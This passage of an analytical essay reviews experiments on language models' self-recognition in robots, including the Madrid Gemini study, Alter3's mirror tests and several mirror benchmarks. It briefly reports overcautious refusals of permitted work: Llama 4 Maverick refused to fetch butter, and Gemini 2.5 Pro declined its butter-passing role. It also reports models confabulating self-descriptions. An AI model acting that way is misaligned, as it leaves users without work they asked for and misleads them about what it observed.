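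The robot was a Mecabot Pro, a four-wheeled research platform about 54 cm long, 58 cm wide and 23 cm high. It drove around a robotics laboratory for three and a half minutes. Encoders in the wheels supplied its position, orientation and speed, and an accelerometer measured its acceleration. A laser scanner measured distances to obstacles, and a camera on top took pictures. Before the model received the data, software reduced the 529 distances from each laser sweep to the distance of the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, and rounded all numbers to one decimal place.

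The prompt introduced the model as "a new existing being in a dynamic environment" whose main objective was to find out what it was. Dellibarda Varela avoided the word "robot" and renamed the sensors, so that the laser data, for instance, became "proximity to obstacles". At every step, the model answered four questions:

- What are your dimensions?
- What type of movement are you performing?
- What type of individual are you?
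- What do you see in the picture?

At each step, the model also received a summary of its earlier guesses, with instructions to weigh the summary and the new data equally. Its answer became the summary for the next step. The weights were frozen, so nothing else carried over between steps. The prompt banned the answer "unknown" because Dellibarda Varela expected the model to cite a lack of data instead of guessing.

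A separate copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the correct answers, scored each response from 0 to 5. The average scores were 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings. At the first step, the model described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0 for identity. The identity score then rose and settled near 4. At step 559, the model described itself as a "mobile indoor robot designed for autonomous navigation" in a place like a gym or warehouse.

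These averages come from 657 observations in a single run. At the stated rate of one sample per second, three and a half minutes should produce only 210. The prompt included a warning that the model's sources of information would be active at different times, so each source's reading may have been counted as a separate observation. Three sources would then produce about 630. If so, many of the guesses used only part of the robot's sensor data, and 657 overstates how many separate times the model observed the laboratory.

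The run was one of 141 trials under the same conditions, and Dellibarda Varela presents it as representative, which is more reassuring than a single trial would be. But without the spread of scores across the trials, it's hard to know whether a half-point gap between two conditions is larger than the usual difference between runs.

### What earned a high score

The scoring rules gave "I am a robot" a 3 for identity. Mentioning wheels, sensors or indoor use raised this to a 4. For a 5, the model had to identify itself as a Mecabot Pro, which it could not have learned from the robot's sensors. The top score therefore depended on knowledge of robotics products.

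The rise from 0 to 4 on a five-point scale also makes the model's improvement look larger than it was. A "static sensing unit" is already a machine with sensors, and the model gave this answer before it had any record of movement. Its main error was "static". Over the rest of the run, it made a real improvement by learning that the machine moved around indoors.

The movement scores have a similar problem. To score a 4 or 5, an answer had to relate the movement to sensor data or to the robot's purpose, and the sample answers repeatedly mention laser scanners and encoders. Dellibarda Varela's example of robust inference about motion is an answer in which the model wrote that it was making slight adjustments "to maintain balance" and using obstacle-avoidance protocols. A four-wheeled robot on a flat floor doesn't need to balance, so that claim is a mild case of confabulation, and the answer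 as a whole would fit almost any robot in science fiction.

For surroundings, the sample answers at the two highest grades describe a Mecabot Pro in the foreground of the picture. But the camera was on top of the Mecabot Pro, and the prompt told the model that nothing in the picture was itself. A model that followed the prompt would have had difficulty matching those answers, which may partly explain why the average for surroundings was the lowest.

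Size is the most useful of the four questions, because the model can't work out this robot's size from general knowledge about robots. Its average estimates were 24 cm for length, 34 cm for height and 34 cm for width, which were off by 56%, 51% and 41% respectively. Some of that error might come from mislabelling. The prompt asked for height first, but the results table lists length first. If someone copied the numbers into the table in the order the model wrote them, the 24 cm was an estimate of height and only about 6% too large.

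A worse problem is that the prompt showed the format with a sample answer describing a flying blue whale measuring 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 metres. Dellibarda Varela chose an absurd example so that any copying would be obvious, and reports that no trace of the whale appeared in any test. But the dimensions are reasonable for a small robot, and a model that copied them would have been wrong by 23% to 33%, less than any of the three reported errors. The model's estimates were also close enough to the sample that it may have started from those numbers and adjusted them slightly.

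### Taking away sensors and memory

Dellibarda Varela then ran ablations, withholding one source of data at a time. The table gives the average scores.

| Data withheld | Identity | Size | Movement | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.14 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Camera | 1.66 | 3.59 | 3.04 | no picture |
| Wheel encoders | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.19 | 2.56 |
| Accelerometer | 3.59 | 3.99 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
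| Laser distances | 2.84 | 3.96 | 2.78 | 2.64 |

The camera clearly mattered most for how the model identified itself. Without it, the model often called itself an inspection drone holding a fixed position. At one step it cited an upward acceleration of 10.2 metres per second squared as a sign that it was jumping or flying. But an accelerometer at rest reads about 9.8, because it registers the surface beneath it pushing up against gravity, so the robot's would have shown something close to 10.2 throughout the run, even when the robot stood still.

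Gemini could have avoided this mistake, because it had hundreds of readings near 9.8 and a running summary. A system that learned about its body from experience would come to treat such readings as normal, but Gemini interpreted the number as someone who had read about rockets might. The sample answer may also have influenced it, since it gave the whale's type of movement as "flying".

The other rows fit poorly with the idea that the model built up a picture of its body from its sensors. Withholding the encoders or the accelerometer, the two sources that measure the robot's own motion, raised the identity score. Withholding any of the four sources raised the size score. Dellibarda Varela suggests that the model copes better with less data, which may be true, but some of the differences may be variation between runs. The scores are also only loosely related to accuracy. Without the encoders,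 the length and width estimates improved, but the average height estimate was 60 cm, more than two and a half times the real height, and the size score still rose to 3.98.

The size question may have been almost impossible to answer, because all the sensors faced outwards or measured motion, and none measured the robot itself. A person in a dark room can learn their own width by bumping into things, but this robot's navigation software was meant to prevent collisions.

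Removing the memory made the answers incoherent. Scores jumped between 0 and 5 with no trend, because the model had to start over at every step. Only the descriptions of the surroundings stayed coherent, since they required just the current picture. Dellibarda Varela credits the memory with keeping the answers consistent. But the prompt also told the model to keep its answers continuous and to give its past guesses half the weight, so some of the consistency came from following instructions.

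A variation on the memory test supports this more deflationary reading. Instead of a summary, the model received a complete copy of its earlier answers and sensor readings. It then kept its first guess for more than 600 steps, whatever the sensors showed. In one of these tests, its first guess was that it was a "living being (human)", the only time in the study that it identified itself as a person. As with Claudius, the model's text already contained a false description, and the model did not correct it in light of later evidence.

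### What the arrows in the statistical model mean

The claim that the model had to work out what it was before it could work out how it moved comes from a structural equation model. This is a set of regressions that a computer fits together, and it can include quantities that nobody measures directly. It has two parts:

$$Y = \Lambda_y\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

$$\eta = B\,\eta + \Gamma\,\xi + \zeta$$

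Here $Y$ contains the four scores. The inputs, $\xi$, are the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, plus two yes-or-no variables for whether the language model had a picture and whether it had a memory. $\eta$ contains five unmeasured quantities that Dellibarda Varela names past–present memory, dimension awareness, movement awareness, environmental awareness and self-identification. The matrix $\Gamma$ links the inputs to these quantities, $B$ links the quantities to one another, and $\Lambda_y$ links them to the scores. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ are the variation these links don't explain. Each arrow in the diagram represents one number in one of these matrices.

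In the fitted model, environmental awareness depended almost entirely on the camera. Self-identification depended on dimension awareness and past–present memory. Movement awareness depended on memory, environment and self-identification. The model fit the data well by the usual standards, with a comparative fit index of 0.97 out of 1.

A good fit means that this arrangement of arrows reproduces how the scores and inputs vary together, but it doesn't establish which way the arrows should point. Researchers choose the directions before fitting, and a diagram with some of them reversed can often fit equally well. Dellibarda Varela tried several arrangements and kept the one with the best fit, so the fit isn't an independent test of that arrangement. The 657 observations also weren't independent of one another, because each answer was part of the input for the next.

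The arrow from identity to movement has two more specific problems. The judge gave an answer a higher movement score if it related the motion to a robot's sensors or purpose, so a model that had already decided it was a robot would tend to score better on movement because of the marking criteria. The prompt also asked for dimensions, then movement, then identity, so within a single answer the model wrote about movement before identity. The identity could still have come first, either carried over from the previous summary or settled in the network before the model wrote it down, but the scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

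The source of the memory effect is also unclear. In the main run, the summary was available at every step after the first, so a variable recording its presence would hardly ever change. The estimated effect must therefore rest on very few observations or on data from other runs.

The diagram describes the scores that one copy of Gemini gave another. "Self-identification" is a label for whatever produced one column of those scores, not for something anyone found inside Gemini. Dellibarda Varela compares the diagram to the default mode network, a set of connected brain regions involved in autobiographical memory and thinking about oneself. But neuroscientists identified that network by recording from brains, and nobody in Madrid recorded Gemini's internal activity.

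### How far prior knowledge gets

Bayes' rule makes the sceptic's argument about prior knowledge more precise. Let $d$ be the data and $k$ a kind of thing that might have produced it, such as a person, a drone or a wheeled robot. Then

$$P(k \mid d) \propto P(d \mid k)\,P(k)$$

The probability that the source is of kind $k$ depends on how likely a source of that kind is to produce this data and on how plausible that kind was before seeing the data. Gemini could have estimated both from its training text, without any experience of having a body.

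Although the prompt avoided the word "robot", it contained many clues. It gave the orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that engineers use to describe rotations. It also mentioned a camera "attached to the top of your physical structure" and called the model "an autonomous entity". Hardly anything but a machine fits that description, which would explain why the model's first answer was already a machine. Changing positions and pictures of an indoor floor then favour a mobile indoor robot. Without the pictures, an upward acceleration makes a drone look more likely. This explanation accounts for the model's errors as well as its successes. The accelerometer mistake in particular looks like imperfect recall of physics.

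The formula does not refer to whoever is doing the calculation, so the obvious control is to give Gemini the same log and ask what kind of machine recorded it. The study did not include this control. If the answers were as good in the third person as in the first, the "I" in "I am a mobile robot" would contribute nothing to the result. The original experiment was in a way already close to this control. Because the model never chose a movement, its input would have been the same whether the robot was driving around the laboratory or someone was replaying the data. Dellibarda Varela also repeated the tests with a person driving and got very similar results. This is a sign of robustness, as the thesis says, but it also suggests that the exploration described there as "active" contributed nothing beyond the data it produced.

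The prompt also contained part of the answer that the model was supposed to work out. It stated, partly in capital letters, that whatever the model saw in a photo was its surroundings and that the individuals and objects there "are not you". The model therefore didn't have to find the boundary between itself and the laboratory.

The sensor data still affected the model's answers. The model stopped calling itself static once it had data from a moving robot, and without the camera it concluded that it could fly. So a language model can work out from sensor data roughly what kind of machine the data comes from. The evidence that it can work out anything particular to one body, such as its size, is much weaker. The test also used only one robot, so "mobile indoor robot" may have been just a safe guess from pictures taken near the floor of a laboratory. That would be easier to rule out if Gemini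 had also correctly described a legged robot and a real drone from their logs.

The thesis is inconsistent about prior knowledge. In the introduction, Dellibarda Varela describes a model that understands itself "purely from sensory inputs, without any prior context or external information", but in the discussion attributes the results to a combination of sensory data, memory and "latent knowledge acquired during training". The whale is the thesis's main evidence that the prompt didn't bias the answers. But a model needs only ordinary knowledge to reject the idea that it is a 45-centimetre whale in the air. A false but plausible sample answer, such as one describing a legged robot, would have been a harder test.

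The study's wording also became more modest between the thesis and the paper. The thesis has "Self-Awareness" in its title and puts the system at least level with a four-year-old child on Rochat's scale, while the paper's title uses "Self-Recognition". Dellibarda Varela also acknowledges that the run was short because of the cost of processing the data, that the study used one language model, and that there was no evidence that the system monitored its own thinking. The thesis proposes repeating the work with other models and with humanoid robots, adding a mirror test and letting the language model steer.

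### Self-descriptions from models that did steer

The models in Butter-Bench chose their own movements, so one of the objections to the Madrid study doesn't apply to them. But nobody asked them to work out what they were. The system prompt had already told them, so most of their remarks about their body are evidence of how a model uses a description it was given.

Some models used the prompt's description of their body fluently. When Claude Opus 4.1 arrived with the butter, it asked the customer to "retrieve it from my tray". Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms. It did lack arms, but it didn't need them to fetch butter, because the prompt had explained that people would put things on its tray.

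When told to pass the butter in Butter-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the instruction as a reference to the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. The benchmark is named after a scene in which a small robot asks what its purpose is and is appalled to learn that it passes butter. The model quoted the scene, added "I'm not that robot" and offered to help with something else, even though its role in the test was also to be a robot that passes butter.

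GPT-5 gave a better-grounded report. After it noticed an open laptop, an employee asked where the robot was. GPT-5 replied that it was under a large wooden table by the window, near two desks marked on the office map. It couldn't have learned this from the prompt alone and had to combine its photographs with the map. The employee could have checked the answer by looking under the table. But the answer describes the robot's position, and anyone looking at the same photographs and map could have given it.

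When a broken charging dock kept Claude Sonnet 3.5 from recharging its robot, the model wrote pages of comic despair. In the first attempts that Sharrock and colleagues reproduce, it described the hardware in the third person, writing that it had "attempted to dock the robot" and that "the robot's low battery" might be the problem. Some twenty attempts later, it was asking whether it was really a robot and writing therapy notes for a patient called TurtleBot4. The battery level, voltage and current it reported stayed the same throughout, so those readings can't explain the change in how it described itself. The growing transcript of failures is a more likely cause. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same position, only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

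In Andon Labs' early tests, the model steered its robot towards stairs until someone told it that it had wheels. This may be the most informative behaviour, even though it involved no self-description. The Madrid model, by contrast, came to describe itself as a small wheeled robot. Sharrock and colleagues argue that models will have to learn such physical limits for themselves, because nobody could list every constraint of a more complex robot in a prompt. A model may be able to name its kind of body when asked and still not use this information when deciding where to drive. These two cases can't establish that, because they involve different robots and quite possibly different abilities. Nobody asked Andon Labs' model what it was as it approached the stairs, which would have been an easy way to find out.

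## Can it recognise its own movements, limbs and reflection?

In the Madrid experiment, Gemini read a robot's data but never moved the robot, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues couldn't test whether it recognised any movement as its own. Researchers can test this with a mirror. If a model tells a robot to raise an arm and sees the robot in the mirror raise one, it has some evidence that it is looking at the body it controls. A mirror also shows parts of the robot that its camera can't otherwise see.

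### The mirror test and its disputes

Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test for chimpanzees in 1970, and Beulah Amsterdam independently developed one for infants. In both versions, someone secretly puts a mark on the subject's face, like the sticker in Rochat's scale, and the subject passes by using the reflection to find it (Hoffmann and Outrata, *Robot in the mirror*, 2020). Researchers have since reported related behaviour in orangutans, dolphins, elephants and magpies.

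A chimpanzee that passes the mirror test may have a concept of itself and connect it with the image. Or it may have learned only that the movements in the mirror match the ones it feels, and use that match to guide its hand. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) lists several explanations of this kind and cites a study in which monkeys passed after learning to connect what they saw in a mirror with what they felt in their bodies. The monkeys may have come to recognise themselves or just learned how to use a mirror, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

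Failing the mirror test is just as hard to interpret. Dogs fail it, but they rely more on smell than on sight. The blog post *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?* (Pascal, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alexandra Horowitz gave dogs their own scent, both plain and mixed with aniseed oil. The dogs showed little interest in the plain scent but spent longer on the altered one than on anything else. Pascal concludes that the mirror test measures whether an animal notices when something about itself differs from what it expects, and that a fair version for a language model would use text. The objection that a visual test is unfair carries less weight for a model that controls a robot and can see the robot's body only through a camera.

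The mirror test is harder to interpret for language models than for animals, because the models have read about mirrors and about the test itself. A model that writes "that is my reflection" may be repeating what people usually say in front of a mirror.

### Robots that passed before language models

Gold and Scassellati's humanoid Nico recognised itself by movement. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes two early studies. In the first, a robot learned the usual delay between starting a movement and seeing something move. It could then pick out whatever moved within that time. In the second, the robot learned a Bayesian model relating its own motor activity to the motion it saw. A reflection moves when the robot does, so the robot can recognise it in the same way as an arm it sees directly.

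This method requires no social understanding, which counts against the idea that a robot must first learn how others see it. But it covers only the lowest level of Rochat's scale, the match between movement and sight. A mark on the face moves with the face, so checking movement alone would not reveal it. Hoffmann and Outrata therefore had a Nao robot learn what its own face looked like, so that it could detect a mark as new.

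In 2021, Pipitone and Chella described a robot that, according to their paper's title, passed the mirror test "by inner speech", meaning words it produced for itself. In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) group this work with other logic-driven and language-driven approaches, as opposed to those based on movement and sensation. Pipitone and Chella's robot is the closest forerunner of the experiments with language models. Guo and colleagues object that robot studies of both kinds usually simplified the test or gave the robot a lot of prior knowledge. When engineers build a robot to pass the test, its success can show that their mechanism is sufficient, but not that a general-purpose system would come to recognise itself.

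### Alter3 in front of a mirror

Nico had to learn a model of its own movements first. Yoshida, Baba and colleagues tried to do without this step in *Minimal Self in Humanoid Robot “Alter3” Driven by Large Language Model* (2024). Alter3, at the University of Tokyo, has 43 joints and other moving parts driven by compressed air. Without any change to its weights, GPT-4 described a movement in about ten lines of text, then turned the description into Python code that set the joint angles.

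The researchers put a mirror in front of Alter3 and a camera on its head. The prompt mentioned the mirror and asked GPT-4 to determine whether it controlled the robot. GPT-4 could choose any movement, such as raising the right hand. After each movement, the camera took a picture and GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images, described it. GPT-4 kept a record of its commands and these descriptions, and repeated the check with other parts of the body.

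In ten trials, Alter3's body obeyed GPT-4's commands, and in ten others it ignored them and moved at random. GPT-4 correctly judged whether it controlled the body in 80% of trials in each condition. A model that always claimed control would have scored 100% in the first condition and 0% in the second. Random guessing would get 16 or more of the 20 trials right only about 0.6% of the time. When the body obeyed, most errors came after Alter3 had turned its head and could no longer see itself. When the body moved at random, GPT-4 sometimes mistook a random movement for the one it had commanded.

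GPT-4 could tell whether a robot was following its commands by comparing the text of the command with a written description of a picture of the robot. The picture showed only the final pose, so GPT-4 had no access to the timing that Nico relied on. Yoshida and colleagues, like Tanaka, call this comparison a judgement of agency rather than a feeling of it.

In another version of the test, the prompt did not mention the mirror. GPT-4 then took the reflection for another robot and suggested that their relationship "could be based on imitation", with the other robot programmed to follow its movements. This was understandable, because in a series of still pictures a robot that copies every pose looks much like a reflection. But GPT-4 knew what mirrors were, and it had recognised the robot as the one it controlled when the prompt included a single sentence about a mirror. Yoshida and colleagues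 therefore don't consider the mirror test passed. They suggest that GPT-4 lacked proprioception and an image of what Alter3 looked like.

The third-person control that the Madrid study lacked would be useful here too. GPT-4 could read the commands and picture descriptions from another robot's session and judge whether that robot had obeyed.

### The rubber hand illusion and the knife

Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 treated Alter3's arm as its own. They adapted the test from the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is theirs after someone brushes it and their own hidden hand in time with each other. Researchers can supplement people's reports with involuntary signs of ownership. *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (2015), for example, measures changes in how well the skin conducts electricity.

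The illusion depends on how much the fake hand looks like a real one, on its position and angle, and on whether the touch that people see coincides with the touch they feel. One common explanation, which *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023) reviews, is that the brain infers whether its signals have a common cause. Let $v$ be the position of the hand that the person sees, $p$ the position that proprioception indicates, and $C$ the number of causes behind them. Then

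$$P(C=1 \mid v,p) = \frac{P(v,p \mid C=1)\,P(C=1)}{P(v,p \mid C=1)\,P(C=1) + P(v,p \mid C=2)\,P(C=2)}$$

If the seen and felt positions of the hand are close, a single hand is the more likely explanation, so the brain merges the two estimates and the real hand seems to lie nearer the rubber one. If the rubber hand is far away or at an impossible angle, two separate hands become more likely and the illusion weakens. Versions of this model reproduce results from humans, and researchers have applied it to macaques. Yoshida and colleagues also cite a robot whose estimate of its limb's position drifted much as people's do.

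Alter3's test had little in common with this. The researchers gave GPT-4V first-person photographs of a knife pointed at Alter3's own arm. Nobody brushed anything. The model also received no proprioception, so it had the formula's $v$ but no $p$ to merge with it. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that the picture was a first-person view and that the visible arm could be moved. They then asked it to describe the situation and the position of its own body parts, and to state what it would do, "including emotional expressions".

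With the picture at its normal angle, the model withdrew the hand in all five trials. In one answer it wrote that it would do so "with a mix of surprise and fear". When the researchers rotated the picture by 90 degrees, it let go of the blade or picked it up in all five trials. When a cleaning tool replaced the knife, it reached out as if to grasp the tool.

But the model rarely called the hand its own. At the normal angle, it described a prosthetic or mannequin hand in three trials, mentioned that the hand might be its own in one, and didn't comment on whose it was in the other. At 90 degrees, it described a mannequin's hand in four trials and made no comment in the fifth. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against false claims made the model less likely to call the hand its own. A simpler possibility is that "mannequin hand" accurately describes how Alter3's hand looks.

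They interpret the withdrawals as a feeling of ownership without a judgement of ownership, although they also call the avoidance "likely a programmed response". The programmed response is the more plausible explanation. The model received only the photographs and the prompt, and the robot acted out the answer afterwards. The same photographs should therefore produce the same answers without a robot, apart from the usual variation between runs. As Tanaka suggests, the model may only have applied what it had learned about human emotions, which the prompt had asked it to express.

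Even the effect of the angle, which resembles the human result, has a more ordinary explanation. Rotating the picture changed whether the threatened hand was in the foreground. Yoshida and colleagues note that the model sometimes tried to control the hand that held the knife, so the rotation may only have changed which hand it treated as the viewer's. To test this, the researchers could show the model the same photographs with a prompt that describes the arm as somebody else's.

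Another 2024 study, *Embodied Cognition and Self-Concept of GPT-4 Turbo Vision through Robotics*, published in the State University of New York's repository, reports that GPT-4 Turbo recognised itself in a mirror when connected to a robot. Alter3's results suggest that such a test should include a condition in which the body does not move as the model commands. Without one, the model could pass just by identifying a robot in a picture and assuming it was the one from its prompt.

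### A body of unknown colour

Ziliotto and colleagues designed a test in which a model has to act on what it learns about itself. Eight vision-language models each controlled a humanoid in a physics simulator and saw the room from the humanoid's point of view, which never directly showed the colour of its body. In most conditions, the room contained three coloured cubes, and the model had to walk to the one that matched its own body.

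At each step, the model received the current picture, its position, its previous step and a running summary that it had written itself. It could move forward or back, turn 30 degrees or declare that it was done, and it had at most 100 steps. It also had to fill in a field stating what colour it was. There were five conditions:

- **Mirror.** The room had a reflective surface without a frame or label.
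- **No mirror.** The researchers removed the surface and left the task unchanged, so the model had no way to see its colour.
- **False colour.** The mirror was there, but the system prompt gave the wrong body colour.
- **Other agents.** Between one and six other humanoids moved about, visible both directly and in the mirror.
- **Partly hidden mirror.** Clutter and other robots obscured the mirror. There was no cube to choose, and the researchers scored the final colour the model gave for itself.

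The main measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the model made the right final choice. Random guessing would score 0.33 in the first four conditions, where the model chooses among three cubes, and 0.10 in the last, where it chooses among ten colours. Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded whether the mirror came into view before the decision, whether the model stated the right colour at least once, and whether it named a colour before seeing any mirror evidence. The table gives the success rates for five of the eight models.

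| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour | Other agents | Partly hidden mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Each rate comes from 21 episodes, so a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, and two such rates have to differ by about 0.3 before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Claude's drops from 0.91 to 0.52 and to 0.14 are large enough, but its drop to 0.67 among other agents could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude by one episode in that condition.

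### What the mirror contributes

Claude scored 0.91 with a mirror but 0.52 without one, so the 0.91 alone is not clear evidence of recognition. The difference between the two conditions is a better measure of what the reflection contributed. The mirror raised Claude's score by 38 percentage points, Qwen 3.6 Plus's by 57, GPT 5.1's by 33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 5. Gemini's score of 0.43 with the mirror is therefore hardly evidence that it recognised itself.

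This subtraction is flawed because refusing to choose a cube counts as a failure, even though refusing is sensible without a mirror. Qwen chose a cube in only nine of its 21 episodes without a mirror and was right in three, as expected from guessing. With the mirror, it chose in 19 and was right in 15. The large difference between its scores partly reflects its caution without a mirror, whereas Claude chose a cube every time.

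Another approach is to compare each score with chance. Suppose a model knows its colour in a fraction $k$ of episodes and guesses among the three cubes in the rest. Its success rate $s$ is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{3s-1}{2}$$

With the mirror, $k$ is about 0.86 for Claude, 0.29 for GPT 5.1 and 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula doesn't suit models that often fail to choose, such as Ministral. It chose a cube in only three of its 21 episodes with the mirror, and was right in two of those three. In the false-colour and other-agents conditions, it was right in 12 of the 14 episodes in which it chose. Ministral's low scores are therefore mostly due to not finishing the task, and are weak evidence about whether it could read its reflection.

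The right estimate for Claude depends on why it scored 0.52 without a mirror. Guessing would produce 11 or more correct choices out of 21 about 5.6% of the time, so one of the study's eight models could easily score that high by luck. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute the score to guessing or to some shortcut. Even if we take the 0.52 at face value, the gap between Claude's scores with and without a mirror would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so the reflection did help it choose.

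Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done poorly because it decided too quickly. With the mirror, it decided after 24 steps on average, and in five of the 21 episodes it never had the mirror in view. Among other agents, it took 43 steps, saw the mirror in all but one episode and scored 0.71. This suggests that a model can be able to use a reflection but still fail to look for one.

### When the prompt gives a false colour

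The false-colour condition tests whether a model follows its prompt or its sensors when the two conflict. In the other cube conditions, the system prompt opened with "You are a robot control agent." Here it opened with the wrong colour instead, such as "You are a red robot" for a blue robot. The model still had to identify its colour from mirror evidence.

With the false prompt, Claude chose the right cube in three of 21 episodes, even though the mirror was in view for 37 steps on average, compared with 22 when the prompt was accurate. In eight episodes it named a wrong colour before seeing the mirror, and it corrected itself in only one of them. GPT 5.1 did as well with the false prompt as without it. It corrected six of 12 such mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected eight of ten.

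Claude may have deferred to the system prompt because developers train models to treat it as authoritative. It may also have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false premise. A model that believes it is red and sees a blue robot on an unlabelled surface could infer that the blue robot is someone else, much as GPT-4 did with Alter3's reflection. But Claude had plenty of steps left and could have turned to see whether the blue robot turned too. Whatever the reason, it relied on the text over the camera when describing its own body, as a sceptic would predict. GPT 5.1's results don't fit that prediction nearly as well.

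Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, stated its true colour at some point in 20 of the 21 episodes but chose the matching cube in only seven. It never finished some of the other episodes, but in at least seven it had named the right colour and still picked the wrong cube.

### Naming a colour before seeing it

Ziliotto and colleagues count an episode as confabulation if the model names a colour for itself without first seeing any mirror evidence. Claude did this in 62% of episodes with the mirror and in all of them without it. Removing the mirror raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 24% to 95%. GPT 5.1's rate barely changed, from 33% to 38%, and it searched for 98 steps on average before choosing a cube anyway. Ministral's rate stayed at 24%.

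Part of the rise comes from how confabulation was measured. With a mirror, a model can confabulate only until the mirror comes into view, but without one, any colour it names in up to 100 steps counts as confabulation. The prompt also encouraged guessing, because it instructed models to use mirror evidence even when the researchers had removed the mirror, and it required an entry in the identification field at every step. But it also instructed them not to invent visual evidence, and GPT 5.1's low rate suggests that models could avoid guessing.

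Claude's early claims are also odd because most of them were right. In the mirror condition, it named a colour too early in 13 episodes. The mirror later came into view in at least 12 of these, and the published figures on self-correction imply that Claude's first claim was wrong in only three, so at least nine of the 12 were right. Random guessing among the three cube colours would get at least nine of 12 right about 0.4% of the time.

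The software may have recorded the mirror as out of view when Claude could already see part of its reflection, in which case some of these "confabulations" were accurate observations. Alternatively, something else in the scene may have revealed the colour, which would also help explain Claude's score without a mirror. However, no other model did clearly better than chance in that condition, so if there was such a clue, Claude must have been the only model to use it.

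When other agents were present, the pattern reversed. Claude named a colour early in ten episodes and was wrong in nine, presumably because it had mistaken another agent for itself. After seeing the mirror, it gave the right colour in all nine. This is quite good evidence that Claude can revise a description of its body when it sees more, at least if the mistake didn't come from the system prompt.

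### Telling its own reflection from others

Ziliotto and colleagues intended the other-agents condition to test whether a model could find the reflection that moved when it did. Claude, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose the right cube at about twice the chance rate, but they could have done so without comparing movements. When a robot faces a mirror squarely, its own reflection is straight ahead, so a model that picked the robot in the middle of the picture would often be right.

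A stronger test would borrow Alter3's second condition and break the link between command and movement. The simulator could delay the model's reflection or make it turn the wrong way while another robot copied the model's movements. A system that recognises itself by movement should then make a predictable mistake. Robots without a language model can already pick out their own body among others by matching commands to motion. This is harder for a language model that sees one still picture per step, because it must rely on a written description of the earlier picture.

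The last condition is the least informative, because the prompt told the models only to explore the room and observe the other robots, not to report their own colour. In most of the failures the model didn't commit to a colour, which is natural when none was requested. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that recognition breaks down when something partly hides the mirror, and Claude's score appears to fall sharply, to 0.48. But that score represents ten correct answers out of 21, well above the one in ten that guessing among the colours would give.

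### Reaching for a mark

*MirrorBench* is closer to Gallup's original mirror test. Guo and colleagues placed a mark on a simulated body in front of a mirror and had 18 models move a hand to it, one small step at a time in any of six directions. The scene was the same at all four levels, but the prompt gave less help at each successive level. People who used the same pictures and commands succeeded every time.

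| Level | What the prompt contained | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mirror's presence and a template for reasoning about it | 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 1 | The mirror's presence | 27% (GPT-4.1) |
| 2 | No mention of the mirror | 0% (all models) |
| 3 | No mention of the mirror, or that the mark was on the model's own body | 3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Performance collapsed between levels 1 and 2 because of systematic errors rather than random movement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 59% of the distance to the mark on average at level 1, but at level 2 it ended more than twice as far from the mark as it had started. Guo and colleagues attribute such results to "mirror-self confusion", in which a model keeps steering the hand towards the reflected body instead of the real one. This confusion also explains why many models did worse than an agent that moved at random.

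At level 3, reaching for the glass is sensible, since nothing in the prompt connects the mark to the model's body. Level 2 is the fairer test, and every model failed it. The models generally did better with human-looking bodies than with robotic ones, which Guo and colleagues attribute to training data containing far more people than robots. A system that had learned to recognise its body by controlling it should be less affected by whether the hand looks human.

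*MirrorBench* and the Alter3 study both found that recognition depended on the prompt mentioning a mirror. Claude's 0.91 may also depend on this, because the prompt in Ziliotto and colleagues' test always referred to mirror evidence. They left the mirror unlabelled so that models would have to discover it, but the prompt's wording makes that much easier by revealing that there is a mirror somewhere. Running the test without that phrase would show how much it helps.

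### Newer models near mirrors

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or early 2026. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) includes a more recent one, GPT-6 Astra, alongside four robot policies, which are systems trained to turn camera images into movements. Despite its title, the study measures whether robots in a simulator can still handle objects such as blocks and bottles when mirrors are nearby, not whether the robots recognise themselves.

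Without mirrors, the five systems each succeeded in 61% to 73% of episodes. Astra's success rate fell from 65.0% to 62.5% beside one mirror, 52.5% beside two and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. The other four systems' rates fell by 41 to 57 percentage points on average. One of them, VPP2, went from 98% to 4% on three grasping tasks on the mirrored tabletop, because it kept closing its gripper where there was no object.

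A mirror can also get in a robot's way, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the policies with plain panels of the same shape. In between 50% and 88% of the failures that occurred with the mirror but not with the panel, the robot touched neither. The robots' movements suggest that they sometimes reached for reflections and sometimes misjudged where the real object was.

Astra did much better. In one task, a T-shaped block touched the mirror, so the block and its reflection looked like one object. Astra pushed the block clear in all 15 attempts, often changing direction after it hit the glass. Astra could therefore work out which part of the combined shape it could move.

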